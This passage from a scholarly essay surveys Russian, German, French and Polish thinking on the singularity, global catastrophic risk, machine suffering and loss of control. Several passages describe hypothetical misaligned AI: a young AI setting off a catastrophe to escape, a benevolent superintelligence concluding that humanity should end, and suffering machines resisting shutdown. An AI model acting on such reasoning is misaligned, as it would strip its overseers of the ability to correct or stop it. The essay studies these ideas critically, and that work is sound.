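with C = 1.9 and t* = 2027 for Panov's list, and C = 2.1 and t* = 2029 for the other. As a rough guide, 200 years before the limit there is one turning point per century, and 2,000 years before it there is one per millennium. The curve accounts for 99.9 per cent of the variation in each list. It also has the same form as an equation that Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published in 1960 for the growth of world population, which became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Korotayev concluded that a real regularity lay behind all three.

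However, much of the agreement between the two lists comes from the way he calculated the rate. The wait until the next turning point can never be longer than the time left before t*. If each turning point is at most half as far from t* as the one before it, the wait is also at least half the time left, so y must lie between 1/(t* − t) and 2/(t* − t), whichever events are on the list. Nearly all of Panov's entries meet this condition. A factor of two is tiny compared with a range of eight powers of ten, so any list that thins out towards the past at roughly this rate should give an almost perfect fit.

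The lists may contain fewer events further back in time because evolution really has accelerated. In some respects it plainly has, since technology changed more between 1800 and 2000 than in the previous two centuries. But scholars also know far more about recent times and divide them into more periods. Panov's list gives the start of the Middle Ages the same weight as the Cambrian explosion, and a Russian version adds the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. Panov admitted that there was no exact method for selecting events and offered the list as a hypothesis.

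Panov's result also can't count as independent confirmation of the work of the historian Igor Diakonov and the physicist Sergei Kapitza, because he took his periods of human history from them. Both had already concluded that history was accelerating, and Diakonov had even written of a coming "singularity of history".

Korotayev's comparison makes it unlikely that Panov adjusted his list until it fitted, but it doesn't rule out a bias that Panov and Modis share with everyone who looks back from the present. A better test would define a turning point in advance, for example as a measured jump in energy use, and have people who did not know the hypothesis compile the list.

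Korotayev's interpretation of the date is more persuasive than the curve. World population followed von Foerster's equation until the early 1970s, then fell behind it because birth rates dropped. If a curve reaches infinity on a given date, the trend must break by then, but the curve doesn't show what will break it. Korotayev expected the trend in evolution as a whole to break too, and took the late-2020s date as a sign that acceleration was giving way to a long slowdown. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, a later article in the same field, also expects the trend to end as the population trend did.

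### Nazaretyan: power and self-restraint

Akop Nazaretyan, a Moscow psychologist, was less cautious about the date of the singularity and more interested in whether people would survive it. Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, wrote that Panov, Kurzweil and the Australian economist Graeme Snooks had independently dated the singularity to around the middle of this century. Korotayev corrected him, noting that Panov's date was 2004, Snooks had not calculated one, and Kurzweil had never fitted the curve in question.

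Nazaretyan's own contribution does not need the date. His "law of techno-humanitarian balance" holds that the more powerful a society's weapons and means of production become, the better its restraints on behaviour must be if it is to survive. He called the ability to avoid self-inflicted disasters internal sustainability, S_i. It rises with the quality of cultural regulation, R, and falls as technological potential, T, grows. In its simplest form,

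S_i = R/T

If technology doubles in power and restraint stays the same, internal sustainability halves, and the society becomes more vulnerable to its own leaders and crowds. But external sustainability, the ability to withstand droughts, invasions and other outside shocks, rises with technological power.

He traced the problem back to the first stone tools. Animals with dangerous natural weapons usually have instincts that inhibit them from killing their own kind, but early humans had no such instincts to match their choppers, which they used to crush one another's skulls. In his account, the groups that survived were restrained by irrational fears, above all the fear that the dead would take revenge. Later societies faced the same problem when success with a new technology produced a feeling of omnipotence and a taste for "small victorious wars", which lowered R when it needed to rise.

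The law is hard to test because nobody can measure R separately. One can always explain a society's collapse by saying it had too little restraint, and its survival by saying it had enough. Nazaretyan proposed checking the law with the bloodshed ratio, the number of killings in a period relative to population. If surviving societies have learned restraint, the ratio should not rise as weapons improve, and he found that over millennia it has fallen. Between 2000 and 2010, about 500,000 people a year died violently in a population approaching 7 billion, or roughly 7 per 100,000, which was fewer than died by suicide.

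This is evidence against the idea that better weapons always mean more killing, but it is poor evidence about catastrophes. Suppose there were a 1 per cent chance each year of a war that killed half of humanity. The average toll would be 500 per 100,000 a year, about seventy times the figure for the 2000s, yet nine decades out of ten would pass without such a war. Despite the good record, Nazaretyan thought that matters had worsened since 2011 and that the astronomer Martin Rees's estimate of even odds that civilisation would survive the century had become too optimistic.

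Nazaretyan imagined three outcomes: decline to a planet without life or mind, a temporary standstill, or a leap to a civilisation able to act on a cosmic scale. AI plays a small part in all three. He mentions a merged human and machine intelligence mainly to suggest that it, too, might need an enemy to hold it together. His formula treats technology as something people use, well or badly. A machine that pursued its own goals would not fit unless R also covered people's ability to control machines, and the law would then mean only that control must keep up with capability. The formula is more useful for considering what people would do with a machine that obeyed them. Truong thought that competition would stop owners from using the off switch. Nazaretyan would answer that a society overconfident after its successes might not want to use it.

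He came to this concern independently. By 1991 he had published a book on intelligence in the universe, which included the idea that natural selection among civilisations eliminates the self-destructive ones.

### What the curve says about AI

Panov himself denied that the curve had anything to do with AI. He called the assumptions behind the technological singularity very poorly founded in his slides for a talk to a Russian association of futurologists, Panov (2013), *Искусственный интеллект и теорема Пенроуза* ("Artificial intelligence and Penrose's theorem"). In a longer version, Panov (2018), *Перспективы искусственного интеллекта и теорема Пенроуза* ("Prospects for artificial intelligence and Penrose's theorem"), he told the audience not to confuse that singularity with the evolutionary ones, and concluded that nothing yet pointed to strong AI in any foreseeable future. By strong AI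 he meant a machine that surpasses the collective mind of humanity in every respect.

He was right to keep the two apart, because the series contains only dates. The formula would fit equally well whether the turning point after 1950 was AI, genetic engineering, a world government or a collapse. It also cannot show whether a machine would let people switch it off.

Panov also argued against the early arrival of strong AI on the grounds that Kurzweil overrated hardware. In 1975 the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovsky had predicted that within a few decades machines would certainly surpass the human mind in its main respects. Panov observed that computers had since become about 10 billion times faster, but no such machine had appeared. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, all of them mapped, and any computer is fast enough to simulate them. Researchers had been trying since the mid-1990s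 but could reproduce little beyond the worm's movement, because they did not know how its nervous system works.

Panov also thought Kurzweil might have underestimated the brain's computing power. Counting signals between neurons gives about 10¹⁶ operations a second. If the protein tubes inside each neuron also compute, as some researchers have proposed, the figure is 10²⁶, and computers would not match even one person until about 2070. He also relied on an argument by the British physicist Roger Penrose that no classical computer can match human understanding, because mathematicians can see the truth of statements that a given formal system cannot prove. The usual reply is that people can see this only if they know the system is consistent, and nobody knows that about whatever system might describe their own mind.

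The worm example is a good objection to the claim that fast hardware is enough, but it shows only that copying a nervous system is hard. Engineers might still reach similar abilities by another route. The rest of Panov's argument has aged badly. He said that machine translation had hardly improved since the early 1990s and that neural networks and reinforcement learning might be inadequate in principle. He added that extrapolating zero into any future gives zero. Developers have since used those methods, on classical computers, to build systems that translate, write and program well.

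Panov's scaling law is independent work, but it isn't about losing control of AI. Where his talks deal with AI, he responds to Kurzweil by denying that the machine Kurzweil predicts is coming. Shklovsky made his prediction ten years after Good described an intelligence explosion. It shows that at least one prominent Soviet scientist expected superhuman machines, though he describes them as progress in the passage Panov quotes.

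### Turchin's catalogue

The transhumanist circle's starting point was the risk of human extinction. Its most productive writer was Alexei Turchin, whose main book appeared in English as *Structure of the global catastrophe: Risks of human extinction in the XXI century* (2008). A more popular book, *Война и еще 25 сценариев конца света* ("War and 25 more scenarios of the end of the world"), came out in Moscow the same year.

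*Structure of the global catastrophe* covers single causes of extinction, such as nuclear war, engineered disease, nanotechnology, AI and natural disasters, and then considers how they could combine. Another long part lists the reasoning errors that lead people to misjudge such risks. Considering combinations is sensible, because a war and an epidemic that most people would survive separately may together cause extinction if the war destroys the laboratories that would have made the vaccine. But ten causes give 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, and a list alone doesn't show which of them deserve attention.

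The chapter on AI follows the main points of Yudkowsky's argument, but Turchin adds other ways disaster could happen. Several AIs might develop slowly and fight one another, or a state that watches and directs all its citizens might gradually hand over its functions until the system of control was itself the AI. This last scenario is closer to Lem's electrocracy than to anything in Yudkowsky, because people lose control without a battle against a machine.

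Bostrom (2008) contributed a foreword. His institute's website lists it under the odd title *Parenthetical word*. This is probably a literal translation of *vvodnoe slovo*, which can mean introductory remarks but is also the grammatical term for a parenthesis. The site also lists Turchin's book. Turchin also translated Yudkowsky into Russian, including the 2006 chapter on AI as a factor in global risk and a companion chapter on biased judgement.

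These texts were available to the universal historians. A Russian website on synergetics, the study of self-organising systems from which Nazaretyan took much of his vocabulary, hosts a Russian version of Bostrom's paper on extinction scenarios, *Угрозы существованию человечества*, and an English copy of Yudkowsky's chapter. Nazaretyan's 2017 article cites Kurzweil, Rees and Bill Joy, but not Bostrom or Yudkowsky. If he had read them, they had not changed his view of where the danger came from.

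Turchin's intellectual surroundings help explain why ideas about extinction and AI reached Russia together. Russian transhumanists had a precedent in cosmism, a tradition begun by the nineteenth-century philosopher Nikolai Fedorov, who wanted science to abolish death and resurrect the dead. Turchin worked with Mikhail Batin's Science for Life Extension Foundation, and the two men wrote *Futurology. XXI Century* (2012), subtitled "Immortality or Global Catastrophe". Anyone who takes immortality seriously has reason to care about extinction, because a person who never aged would still die if everyone did. With a 0.2 per cent risk of extinction each year, such a person could expect to live about 500 years.

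Academic philosophers discussed transhumanism, but in connection with a different subject. In April 2013 the Russian Academy of Sciences' council on the methodology of AI (НСМИИ РАН) set aside half an hour for the results of a conference in Belgorod named "Global Future 2045". The phrases "anthropological crisis" and "transhumanist projects" in the conference title concern what people might turn themselves into.

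By the sources test, Turchin's concern about AI is imported, although he wrote in Russian and worked for a Russian foundation. Without Yudkowsky and Bostrom, the AI chapter would lose its main reason for alarm. Turchin added breadth and refused to assume that the most discussed scenario was the most likely.

### The catalogue in English

Turchin later used the method in an English-language paper, *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, written with the American engineer David Denkenberger. It sorts several dozen AI catastrophes by how powerful the AI is and by who or what causes the harm. Turchin and Denkenberger complained that debate clustered around two extremes, unemployment and the "paperclip maximizer", a superintelligence that turns the world into some pointless product.

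| Power of the AI | People cause the harm | The AI causes the harm | Several agents interact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow AI, below human level | Swarms of killer drones; a wrong command to a robot army | Ransomware that improves itself | An economy that grows without humans |
| Young AI, slightly above human level | A doomsday weapon used for blackmail | A catastrophe that the AI sets off in order to escape | Robots replace people |
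| Mature AI, in control of the Earth | An AI that serves malevolent owners | The paperclip maximizer | A cold war between two AIs |

Turchin and Denkenberger openly take their baseline, in which one AI begins to improve itself and outgrows all others, from what they call the "canonical works" of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. They present as new the idea of a "young AI", which is only a little cleverer than people and already improving itself. It has to fight for survival and might do great damage because it is still weak. They also draw attention to viruses that use narrow AI, and to an all-powerful AI that one day stops working when a civilisation depends on it.

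The section on viruses has held up well. It describes a program that reads a person's email and writes a convincing message, such as an offer of the new version of an article, and argues that this doesn't require a full understanding of language. Methods for controlling a superintelligence would be of little use against such a program, since a narrow system depends on the people who deploy it. One cell of the table, on an economy that grows without humans, contains more or less all of Truong's theory, but it is no more prominent in the classification than the killer drones.

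Turchin and Denkenberger say that exhaustive lists can map the future, but that theirs probably omits some of the most serious risks. They leave the relative probability of the scenarios to later work, so a government with money for only one precaution could not use the table to choose it. The classification is more useful for checking other people's plans. Someone who proposes a remedy for the paperclip maximizer can go through the table and see how many of the other scenarios the remedy would not address.

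By then Turchin was writing largely for readers abroad. In the first issue of an English-language newsletter on Russia and global risks, Turchin (2019) noted that most work on preventing global catastrophes took place in the West, mainly in the United States, Britain and Sweden. He thought Russia was especially prone to technological disasters because it combined advanced technology with poor management and a high tolerance of risk. He warned that the best policies elsewhere might not help if a catastrophe began in a country without them.

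### AI as an evolutionary turning point

Since the arrival of ChatGPT, some universal historians, including Korotayev, have given AI the place on the curve that Panov denied it. With Askar Akaev, a mathematician and former president of Kyrgyzstan, and Ilya Ilyin, Korotayev put the probability of human-level AI by 2027–2029 close to one. Their reason, given in *Мир стоит на пороге эпохи технологической сингулярности* (2025) ("The world stands on the threshold of an era of technological singularity"), is that these dates "surprisingly coincided" with those of the evolutionary singularity. They expect 15 to 20 years in which evolution could take different paths, and hope that a symbiosis of people and AI will keep it on a progressive one.

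Korotayev had interpreted these dates in 2018 as the start of a slowdown. Human-level AI may well arrive around then, but the coincidence is a bad reason to expect it. The curve is fitted to events such as the oxygen crisis and the Renaissance and includes no measurement of AI capabilities. Its date is also too imprecise for the coincidence to mean much. Panov obtained 2004 and Korotayev 2027 from nearly the same list of events because they fitted the curve differently.

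The Russian economist Rostislav Kapeliushnikov (2025) argued in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of singularity in economics* that if explosive growth were near, some of the main economic statistics would already look unusual. He concluded that it would not come soon, if at all. He also pointed to Baumol's cost disease: as the most productive industries become cheaper, they make up less of the economy, so overall growth increasingly depends on the slower ones. Both objections concern economic growth, and they are weaker as reassurance about safety because people could lose control of a powerful system before it had much effect on national accounts.

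Leonid Grinin, who has often written with Korotayev, sees AI as part of a "Cybernetic Revolution" in which self-regulating systems take over more and more human work. In *The Evolution of Artificial Intelligence*, Grinin, Grinin and Grinin (2024) expect chatbots to begin replacing people in much intellectual work within 5 to 15 years. But they dismiss the fear that AI will subjugate humanity as "technological hysteria", stirred up partly to raise share prices. They think the danger comes from governments, intelligence services, large corporations and a group they call "globalists", who could use AI to gain uncontrollable power over everyone else.

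The concern about concentrated power is reasonable, even if "globalists" is too vague a term to test. Their argument against the other fear is that "any technology is controlled by those who control it". This is true by definition, but it doesn't show that anyone will control a given machine. Elsewhere they warn that people may recognise the dangers of AI only when it is too difficult to change anything, and they call for regulation well in advance. Yudkowsky wanted the problem solved in advance for much the same reason, though he expected the machine's designers to solve it.

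## Artificial suffering and the benevolent machine: Thomas Metzinger

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, came to AI from the study of consciousness. Unlike Turchin, he started with the harm people could do to machines. He argued that nobody should build a machine that could be conscious, because the first ones would probably suffer. In 2017 he added a thought experiment about a benevolent, very intelligent machine that concludes it would be best if humanity ceased to exist.

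### The case against conscious machines

*On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) traces the argument about suffering to a page in a book Metzinger published in 2003. In *Two Principles for Robot Ethics* (2013), he asked readers to imagine sitting on an ethics committee. Scientists apply for money to breed infants with cognitive, emotional and perceptual deficits, because studying them could help cure psychiatric diseases. Any decent committee would refuse, and he thought building the first conscious machines would be much the same.

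He gave four reasons. Nothing in the concept of consciousness ties it to biology, so machines could have it. The people who create such machines are responsible for what happens to them. The early machines would be half-blind, half-deaf and poor at regulating themselves, so many of their feelings would be negative, and their makers might not notice. Finally, nobody should add to the suffering in the universe without very good reasons.

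The prediction that early machines would suffer is the weakest of these. Moles are nearly blind and do not seem to suffer from it. A machine would suffer from poor sight only if poor sight stopped it from getting something it wanted, and if the failure felt bad. Metzinger argues more convincingly that a system that feels how well it is regulating itself would also feel its failures, and that prototypes fail often. This is plausible for a robot with a body to look after, but less so for a program without one.

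### The self-model

Metzinger's theory of the self explains why he thought a machine could suffer. An animal has to keep track of its own body, feelings and thoughts, and its brain does this by building a model of the whole animal. He calls the conscious part of this model the phenomenal self-model. It is usually "transparent", by which he means that the animal cannot recognise it as a model. In *Artificial Suffering*, Metzinger (2021) compares it to a window that one always looks through and never at. People in pain therefore experience themselves as being in pain, rather than experiencing a model that contains a signal of damage, and they cannot distance themselves from the pain.

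Metzinger set four conditions for suffering. The system must be conscious, it must have a self-model, that model must be able to contain states the system wants to end, and the system must experience those states as irrevocably real. He considered each condition necessary. He did not claim that the four together are sufficient, but because they might be, he would give moral consideration to any system that met them.

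Engineers who reliably blocked one of the conditions would therefore prevent suffering. Metzinger suggested a machine that could recognize its self-model as a model. It would still register that a preference had been frustrated, but would not experience the frustration as its own. This might take more computation, which he thought was why evolution had rarely produced anything like it. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* questions whether anything could serve the function of pain without subjective suffering. If nothing can, companies may have a reason to build machines that suffer. Metzinger feared that such machines would learn faster, especially if they could not turn the suffering off.

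All this depends on Metzinger's claim that suffering requires a self-model. He counted even very rudimentary self-models, so the claim does not rule out suffering in simple animals. But if there can be pain without any sense of whose pain it is, a machine with no self-model could still suffer.

### A machine that wishes people well

Metzinger (2016), in *Suffering*, described "the problem of the benevolent anti-natalist robot". Anti-natalism is the view that coming into existence is a harm, so people should stop having children. A robot whose top priority is minimising suffering might decide to kill every sentient being painlessly. This is close to an ordinary design error, since the programmers gave the robot one goal and left out others.

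The later version removes the error. In the scenario that Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, published on the website Edge, the reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligence exists, and people accept that it surpasses them in moral reasoning as in everything else.
2. It is benevolent and fully respects the values they gave it.
3. It discovers that sentient beings suffer far more than they realise. Evolution has given them a talent for self-deception and an "existence bias", which makes them do almost anything to stay alive.
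4. It studies people's moral judgements and finds that they implicitly rank preventing suffering above creating happiness.
5. It knows that nobody can suffer from not existing.
6. It concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth, and "decides to act benevolently".

In the core anglophone argument, disaster comes from a machine whose goals differ from ours. Metzinger stipulated that his scenario does not have this problem. The machine does not crave resources, and it would end its own existence if it saw good reason to. It has only thought through people's values more consistently than they have, so engineers have no bug to fix. He still expected humanity to declare war on it. Lem's regulator also takes measures that people would refuse if they understood them, but because it overlooks something they care about, whereas Metzinger's machine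 may have found what they care about most.

Metzinger offered the scenario as a test of whether people could answer the machine, not as a forecast. In a German newspaper version that December, he repeated that it was not a prediction and that he attached no probability to it (Metzinger, 2017).

### Could people answer it?

Metzinger ran small pilot studies in which philosophy students' phones vibrated ten times a day for a week. Each time, the students decided whether they would want to relive the moment just before, again and again, in an eternal afterlife. Metzinger reports that they said yes to an average of 11.8 moments, or about 31 per cent, so the average student must have rated about 38 of the 70 signals. When he left out the afterlife and asked only whether they would like to relive the moment, the figure was 28 per cent.

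He did not regard these numbers as significant, and they are weak evidence of suffering, since a painless moment, such as waiting for a bus, is also not worth repeating for eternity. Some students objected that most of their moments were neutral, and Metzinger treated this as an attempt to explain the result away. If every such objection counts as self-deception, nothing people say about their lives can be evidence against the third step. He conceded that the step might be false. Meditation, drugs or neurotechnology might also make it false, perhaps with the superintelligence's help. He called this more cheerful possibility "Scenario 2" but added that wild animals would go on suffering.

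In 2013, as part of his case for an asymmetry between suffering and happiness, Metzinger offered readers one hour of the worst suffering a brain can produce, followed by two hours of the greatest bliss. Many people would refuse, but this may only mean that the worst pain is more intense than the best pleasure. If it is ten times as intense, the hour of pain outweighs the two hours of bliss five times over, without any special moral rule about suffering. The philosopher Karl Popper, whom Metzinger quotes, did propose such a rule. He held that suffering makes a direct moral appeal for help, while there is no similar appeal to increase the happiness of someone who is already doing well.

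Even Popper's rule does not justify the machine's conclusion, because it is a reason to help the suffering first and does not settle whether a life with some suffering in it is worth starting. Metzinger defended only a moderate form of the view. He argued that people accept suffering for the sake of their own goals, as athletes do, and that we have to minimise the suffering that nothing can compensate. He wanted to know which kinds of compensation the sufferers would accept in retrospect. By that standard, it matters a great deal that most people look back and are glad to have lived, a judgement that the machine in his 2017 scenario dismisses as bias.

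The argument also has a gap between its fifth and sixth steps. Nobody can suffer from not existing, but nobody can benefit from it either, because someone who doesn't exist has no interests. The South African philosopher David Benatar, whom Metzinger cites, fills the gap with another asymmetry. He holds that the absence of pain is good even if no one enjoys it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone misses out. On that view, never existing is better than any life that contains pain. This moral claim is contested, and knowing more facts would not settle it.

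I think the wish to live causes the machine the most trouble.

The machine discounts the preference for staying alive because evolution produced it, but evolution also produced the dislike of pain. Metzinger denies that there are moral facts, so the machine cannot use them to justify keeping one preference and discarding the other. It could ask what people would endorse after careful reflection, but most would endorse staying alive. If the machine replies that this reflection is biased too, it is judging people by a standard they never gave it, and the second step no longer holds.

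Lukas Gloor, a researcher who had written about AI with Metzinger two years earlier, made a related objection within weeks in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger’s BAAN thought experiment*. He argued that there is no uniquely correct way to teach a machine ethics. If it learns people's values from their choices, it will never conclude that their wish to live is a bias. If it works out what better-informed versions of them would want, there are many ways to do so, and they give different results. The designers' choice of method therefore settles much of the answer in advance. Gloor, who himself gives great weight to reducing suffering, also complained that the scenario covers only how life feels and leaves out people's goals and what gives their lives meaning.

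Even if the machine is right, it does not follow that it may act. A doctor who is right about a treatment still needs the patient's consent, and Metzinger notes that anti-natalists generally do not want to kill anyone. If the machine only argued its case, people could listen and go on having children, and they would not have lost control of anything. If it secretly made everyone infertile, it would override the wishes of the living, which it is supposed to respect. Metzinger leaves open what acting benevolently would involve.

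The scenario therefore doesn't show that a machine with our values would end humanity, but it does cast doubt on the idea that getting the values right is enough. Gloor asks whether people should let a machine reach such a conclusion or rule it out beforehand. Ruling it out would also prevent the machine from correcting moral blind spots, which have been common throughout history. One way to avoid much of this dilemma is to let the machine reach any conclusion but require it to get permission before acting. People would then need to be able to refuse permission and switch the machine off, however good its values are.

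### The paper with the Swiss foundation

By then Metzinger had worked with effective altruists. On 12 November 2015 the Stiftung für Effektiven Altruismus, a Swiss foundation, published a discussion paper in German on the opportunities and risks of AI. He wrote it with Gloor, three others from the foundation, and a physicist from Basel.

In *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2015), Mannino, Althaus and colleagues largely follow Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on losing control of AI. They also take four rules for building AI from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and recommend the two men's institutes to readers who want to know more.

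In the chapter on artificial consciousness, Mannino and colleagues used Metzinger's four conditions and warned that a mistake about which machines can suffer could be disastrous because people might make so many of them. They wanted ethics commissions to supervise research on brain-like computers and simulated creatures, as they already supervise animal experiments. They also wanted researchers to avoid or delay creating machines that could suffer. But they rejected a ban on all risky AI research because they thought a ban would only drive the research to countries with lower safety standards.

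Eight professors at German and Swiss universities, including specialists in AI, robotics and law, endorsed the paper's main points. The paper came out at the same time as the Digital-Manifest, a German appeal about data and democracy, and Metzinger discussed it in an interview published as *Fukushima der künstlichen Intelligenz* ("The Fukushima of artificial intelligence"). An English summary, the Effective Altruism Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence* (2015), followed in December. The foundation now marks it as out of date.

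Metzinger's concern about suffering machines passes the sources test from the first section, because he based it on his own theory of the self, along with Popper, animal ethics and Buddhist thought. The benevolent machine is a mixed case, since he took the superintelligence from the English-language debate, and in 2016 called it "Bostromian", but gave his own reason to fear it.

Effective altruists in the Swiss circle already gave priority to reducing suffering, and Metzinger in turn gave them a worked-out account of how a machine could suffer. When the philosopher Sander Beckers discussed the harm people might do to AI, he cited Metzinger and the 2015 paper alongside Bostrom.

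### From the moratorium to AI welfare

In 2021 Metzinger turned his principle into a political demand for a global ban, until 2050, on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. The ban could end earlier or last longer, depending on what scientists learned. He argued that nobody has a good theory of consciousness or of suffering, so nobody can calculate the risk of an "explosion" of suffering among machines that people could copy in huge numbers. The damage might be irreversible, and he considered it wrong to run incalculable risks on that scale. This argument no longer relied on the prediction that early machines would be defective.

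This is a stronger argument, because it needs only a serious possibility. But the same ignorance means that conscious machines might be blissful, so the case for a ban still depends on giving suffering more weight than happiness. The word "knowingly" also causes difficulty. The ban could stop much of advanced AI research if the word covers anyone who admits that a system might conceivably be conscious, but almost none if it covers only those who think consciousness likely. The concern in the 2015 paper about research moving abroad applies as well, particularly if suffering makes machines learn faster.

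*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) calls the argument unsound and says it rests on a category error. It also attributes to Metzinger the claim that conscious machines would cause an explosion of human-like suffering, but he wrote of a risk and stressed that a machine's suffering might be unlike anything people know.

The 2021 article also connects suffering to loss of control. Machines that suffer might learn to recognise suffering in others, come to see it as a shared problem, and impose moral duties on themselves. They might then claim a dignity of their own and defend their existence to protect it. Such machines would resist shutdown out of self-respect, unlike Omohundro's robot, which resists because it wants to play chess, and some people would probably take their side. Several of these steps are uncertain, and most animals that suffer take few, if any, of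 them.

Metzinger had little success with officials. He sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI from 2018 to 2020. By his account, the group deliberately removed three long-term risks from its final documents: an intelligence explosion, an explosion of suffering, and machines that act as moral agents. He mainly blamed industry lobbyists, who saw the subject as bad for marketing.

The subject has since become respectable. Metzinger (2025), in *Applied ethics*, writes that the topic of artificial consciousness, which experts still dismissed in 2019, "is everywhere". He cites the philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long, who put the chance that some AI systems will be conscious by 2030 well above 0.1 per cent and argue that even a much smaller chance would require moral consideration. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic started a research programme on the welfare of its own models. Studying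 the question while continuing to build AI is quite different from what Metzinger asked for in 2021.

Metzinger now also worries about the opposite mistake, and thinks the most immediate danger is "social hallucinations", in which many people believe that machines are conscious when, on the evidence, they very likely are not. He suggests forbidding language models to use the word "I". That might weaken the illusion, but it would also take away the plainest way for a machine that did suffer to say so. He takes seriously another philosopher's suggestion that AI systems might learn to persuade people that they are conscious to gain moral consideration. A machine's statements about its feelings are therefore poor evidence, and there is still no accepted theory of consciousness to check them against.

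## Loss of control as people giving up decisions: French, German and Polish critics

Metzinger's benevolent machine overrides people's wishes for their own good. Other critics in France, Germany and Poland thought people could lose control without a machine overriding anyone. In their account, people and companies hand decisions to machines one at a time, because each handover saves money or trouble, and later find they cannot take the decisions back.

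Suppose a bank lets its lending officers overrule a program that scores borrowers. An officer who overrules it must justify the decision in writing and takes the blame if the loan goes bad, while an officer who follows it takes none. After ten years hardly anyone overrules the program, and the newer officers have never learned to judge a borrower themselves. Nobody at the bank can tell when the program is wrong, even though its scores may well lead to better loans than the officers used to make. The bank also could not manage without the program, even if somebody discovered its errors.

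Yudkowsky's Friendly AI would not help this bank, because the bank's program already has the goal the owners chose. Critics who see the danger this way blame the people who delegate decisions and the companies that sell them the machines. They propose laws, education and sometimes delay. Truong had explained why competition pushes companies to hand over such decisions, but he did not think anyone could stop them.

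### Anders, Jonas and Dupuy

The German philosopher Günther Anders gave an early version of the argument in *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The obsolescence of human beings", 1956). His main example was the atomic bomb. A person can kill thousands, he wrote, but can picture perhaps ten dead and mourn one at most. He called the gap between what people can make and what they can imagine the Promethean gap. He argued that people do not fear their most dangerous products enough, because fear depends on imagining what those products can do.

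Anders also wrote about General Douglas MacArthur, who early in the Korean War proposed measures that could have started a third world war. In Anders's account, MacArthur's superiors took the decision away from him and gave it to an "electric brain", which calculated whether the war's gains would outweigh its losses and produced a result against war. The story is doubtful as history, since President Truman made his own decisions about MacArthur. Anders objected to the delegation even though the machine in his story gave the right answer. He argued that anyone who prepares a question for such a machine has to leave out whatever cannot be expressed as a number, and that people who let it decide have declared their own judgement inferior to the machine's.

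The Promethean gap explains why people might overlook a danger, but it can't show that a particular technology is dangerous, because the gap applies to beneficial technologies too. For example, nobody can picture the millions of people vaccines have saved.

Hans Jonas, who, like Anders, had studied under Martin Heidegger, asked what people owe to those who will live long after them. Older ethics dealt mostly with neighbours and contemporaries, because the effects of human actions did not reach much further. In *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* ("The imperative of responsibility", 1979), Jonas proposed a new rule that people should act so that the effects of what they do are compatible with genuine human life continuing on Earth. He argued that when experts disagree about a technology that could end such life, the pessimistic forecast should count for more. He accepted that people may risk their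 own property, and sometimes their own lives, but he thought nobody has the right to risk the existence of humanity.

The rule is difficult to apply when both choices could end badly. An advanced AI might escape control, but refusing to build it might leave people without a defence against an engineered disease. Jonas would need more than a preference for pessimism to decide which pessimistic forecasts are plausible enough to count.

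In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* ("For an enlightened catastrophism", 2002), the French engineer and philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy argued that people often know a catastrophe is coming but do not believe what they know. He thought lack of knowledge was seldom the real obstacle. He proposed treating the catastrophe as if it were already fixed in the future, so that people would act to prevent it.

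This looks self-defeating, since a successful warning turns out to be false. Let f(p) be the real chance of a catastrophe once people have heard a forecast of p. The forecast is accurate only if f(p) = p. If people always prevent a catastrophe they are told is certain, then f(1) = 0, and a forecast of certainty is never accurate. Now suppose the chance is 50 per cent without a warning and falls in proportion to the alarm, so f(p) = 0.5(1 − p). A forecast of one in three is then accurate, because people who hear it reduce the chance from 50 per cent to exactly one in three. Herbert Simon, an American pioneer of AI, showed in 1954 that an election forecast can also remain accurate after voters hear it, as long as their response changes without sudden jumps as the forecast changes.

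Dupuy might reply that nobody changes course for a one-in-three chance. He proposed announcing the catastrophe as fated, apart from a small margin for accident, and thought this had worked in nuclear deterrence. But such announcements will lose credibility after several averted catastrophes, because people who never believed in the danger will remember only false alarms.

Dupuy came close to the subject of AI when he wrote about nanotechnology and artificial life in the 2000s. He thought future engineers, unlike the incompetent sorcerer's apprentice, would lose control on purpose, because they would want to build systems complex enough to surprise them. His prediction fairly describes how developers later trained large neural networks. None of these three philosophers needed the English-speaking tradition to reach his concern, and Anders published his book nine years before Good described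 an intelligence explosion.

### Two appeals from 2015

In late 2015 nine authors published the *Digital-Manifest* in the German magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft*. The first author was Dirk Helbing, a physicist who had become a professor of computational social science at ETH Zürich. The others included the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and the economist Bruno Frey. The *Digital-Manifest* said that computers would probably surpass people in almost every field between 2020 and 2060, and that Musk, Gates and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak considered superintelligence a serious danger.

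That alarm clearly came from abroad, but most of the manifesto does not depend on it. Helbing and his co-authors thought that companies and governments were moving from programming computers to programming people. A "nudge" is a small change in how someone presents a choice, such as putting the salad before the chips. With enough personal data, a government or company could choose a different nudge for each citizen, which they call "big nudging". People would still feel that they were deciding for themselves.

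The manifesto considers the best case for such a system, in which a wise and well-informed ruler steers everyone towards what is good for them. It argues that even a wise ruler makes mistakes, and that steering everyone the same way makes those mistakes bigger. For example, in 2009 governments encouraged everybody to get vaccinated against swine flu, and some vaccinated people developed narcolepsy, so more effective nudging would have led to more cases.

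The example is one-sided because it leaves out the people the vaccine protected, but the general point about shared mistakes is sound. A society can become more fragile by relying on a single decision-maker, even one that makes fewer mistakes. Suppose a thousand towns each face a decision that goes wrong one time in ten. If they decide separately, about 100 get it wrong, and the other 900 can help them and learn from their mistakes. If they all follow one program that errs one time in twenty, the average number of mistakes falls to 50, but one time in twenty every town gets it wrong together, and none is left to show that another choice would have worked.

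Helbing and his co-authors wanted decentralised information systems, filters that users control, and stronger protection of "informational self-determination", a right Germany's Constitutional Court had recognised in a 1983 judgment on the census. They did not draw these proposals from Bostrom or Yudkowsky.

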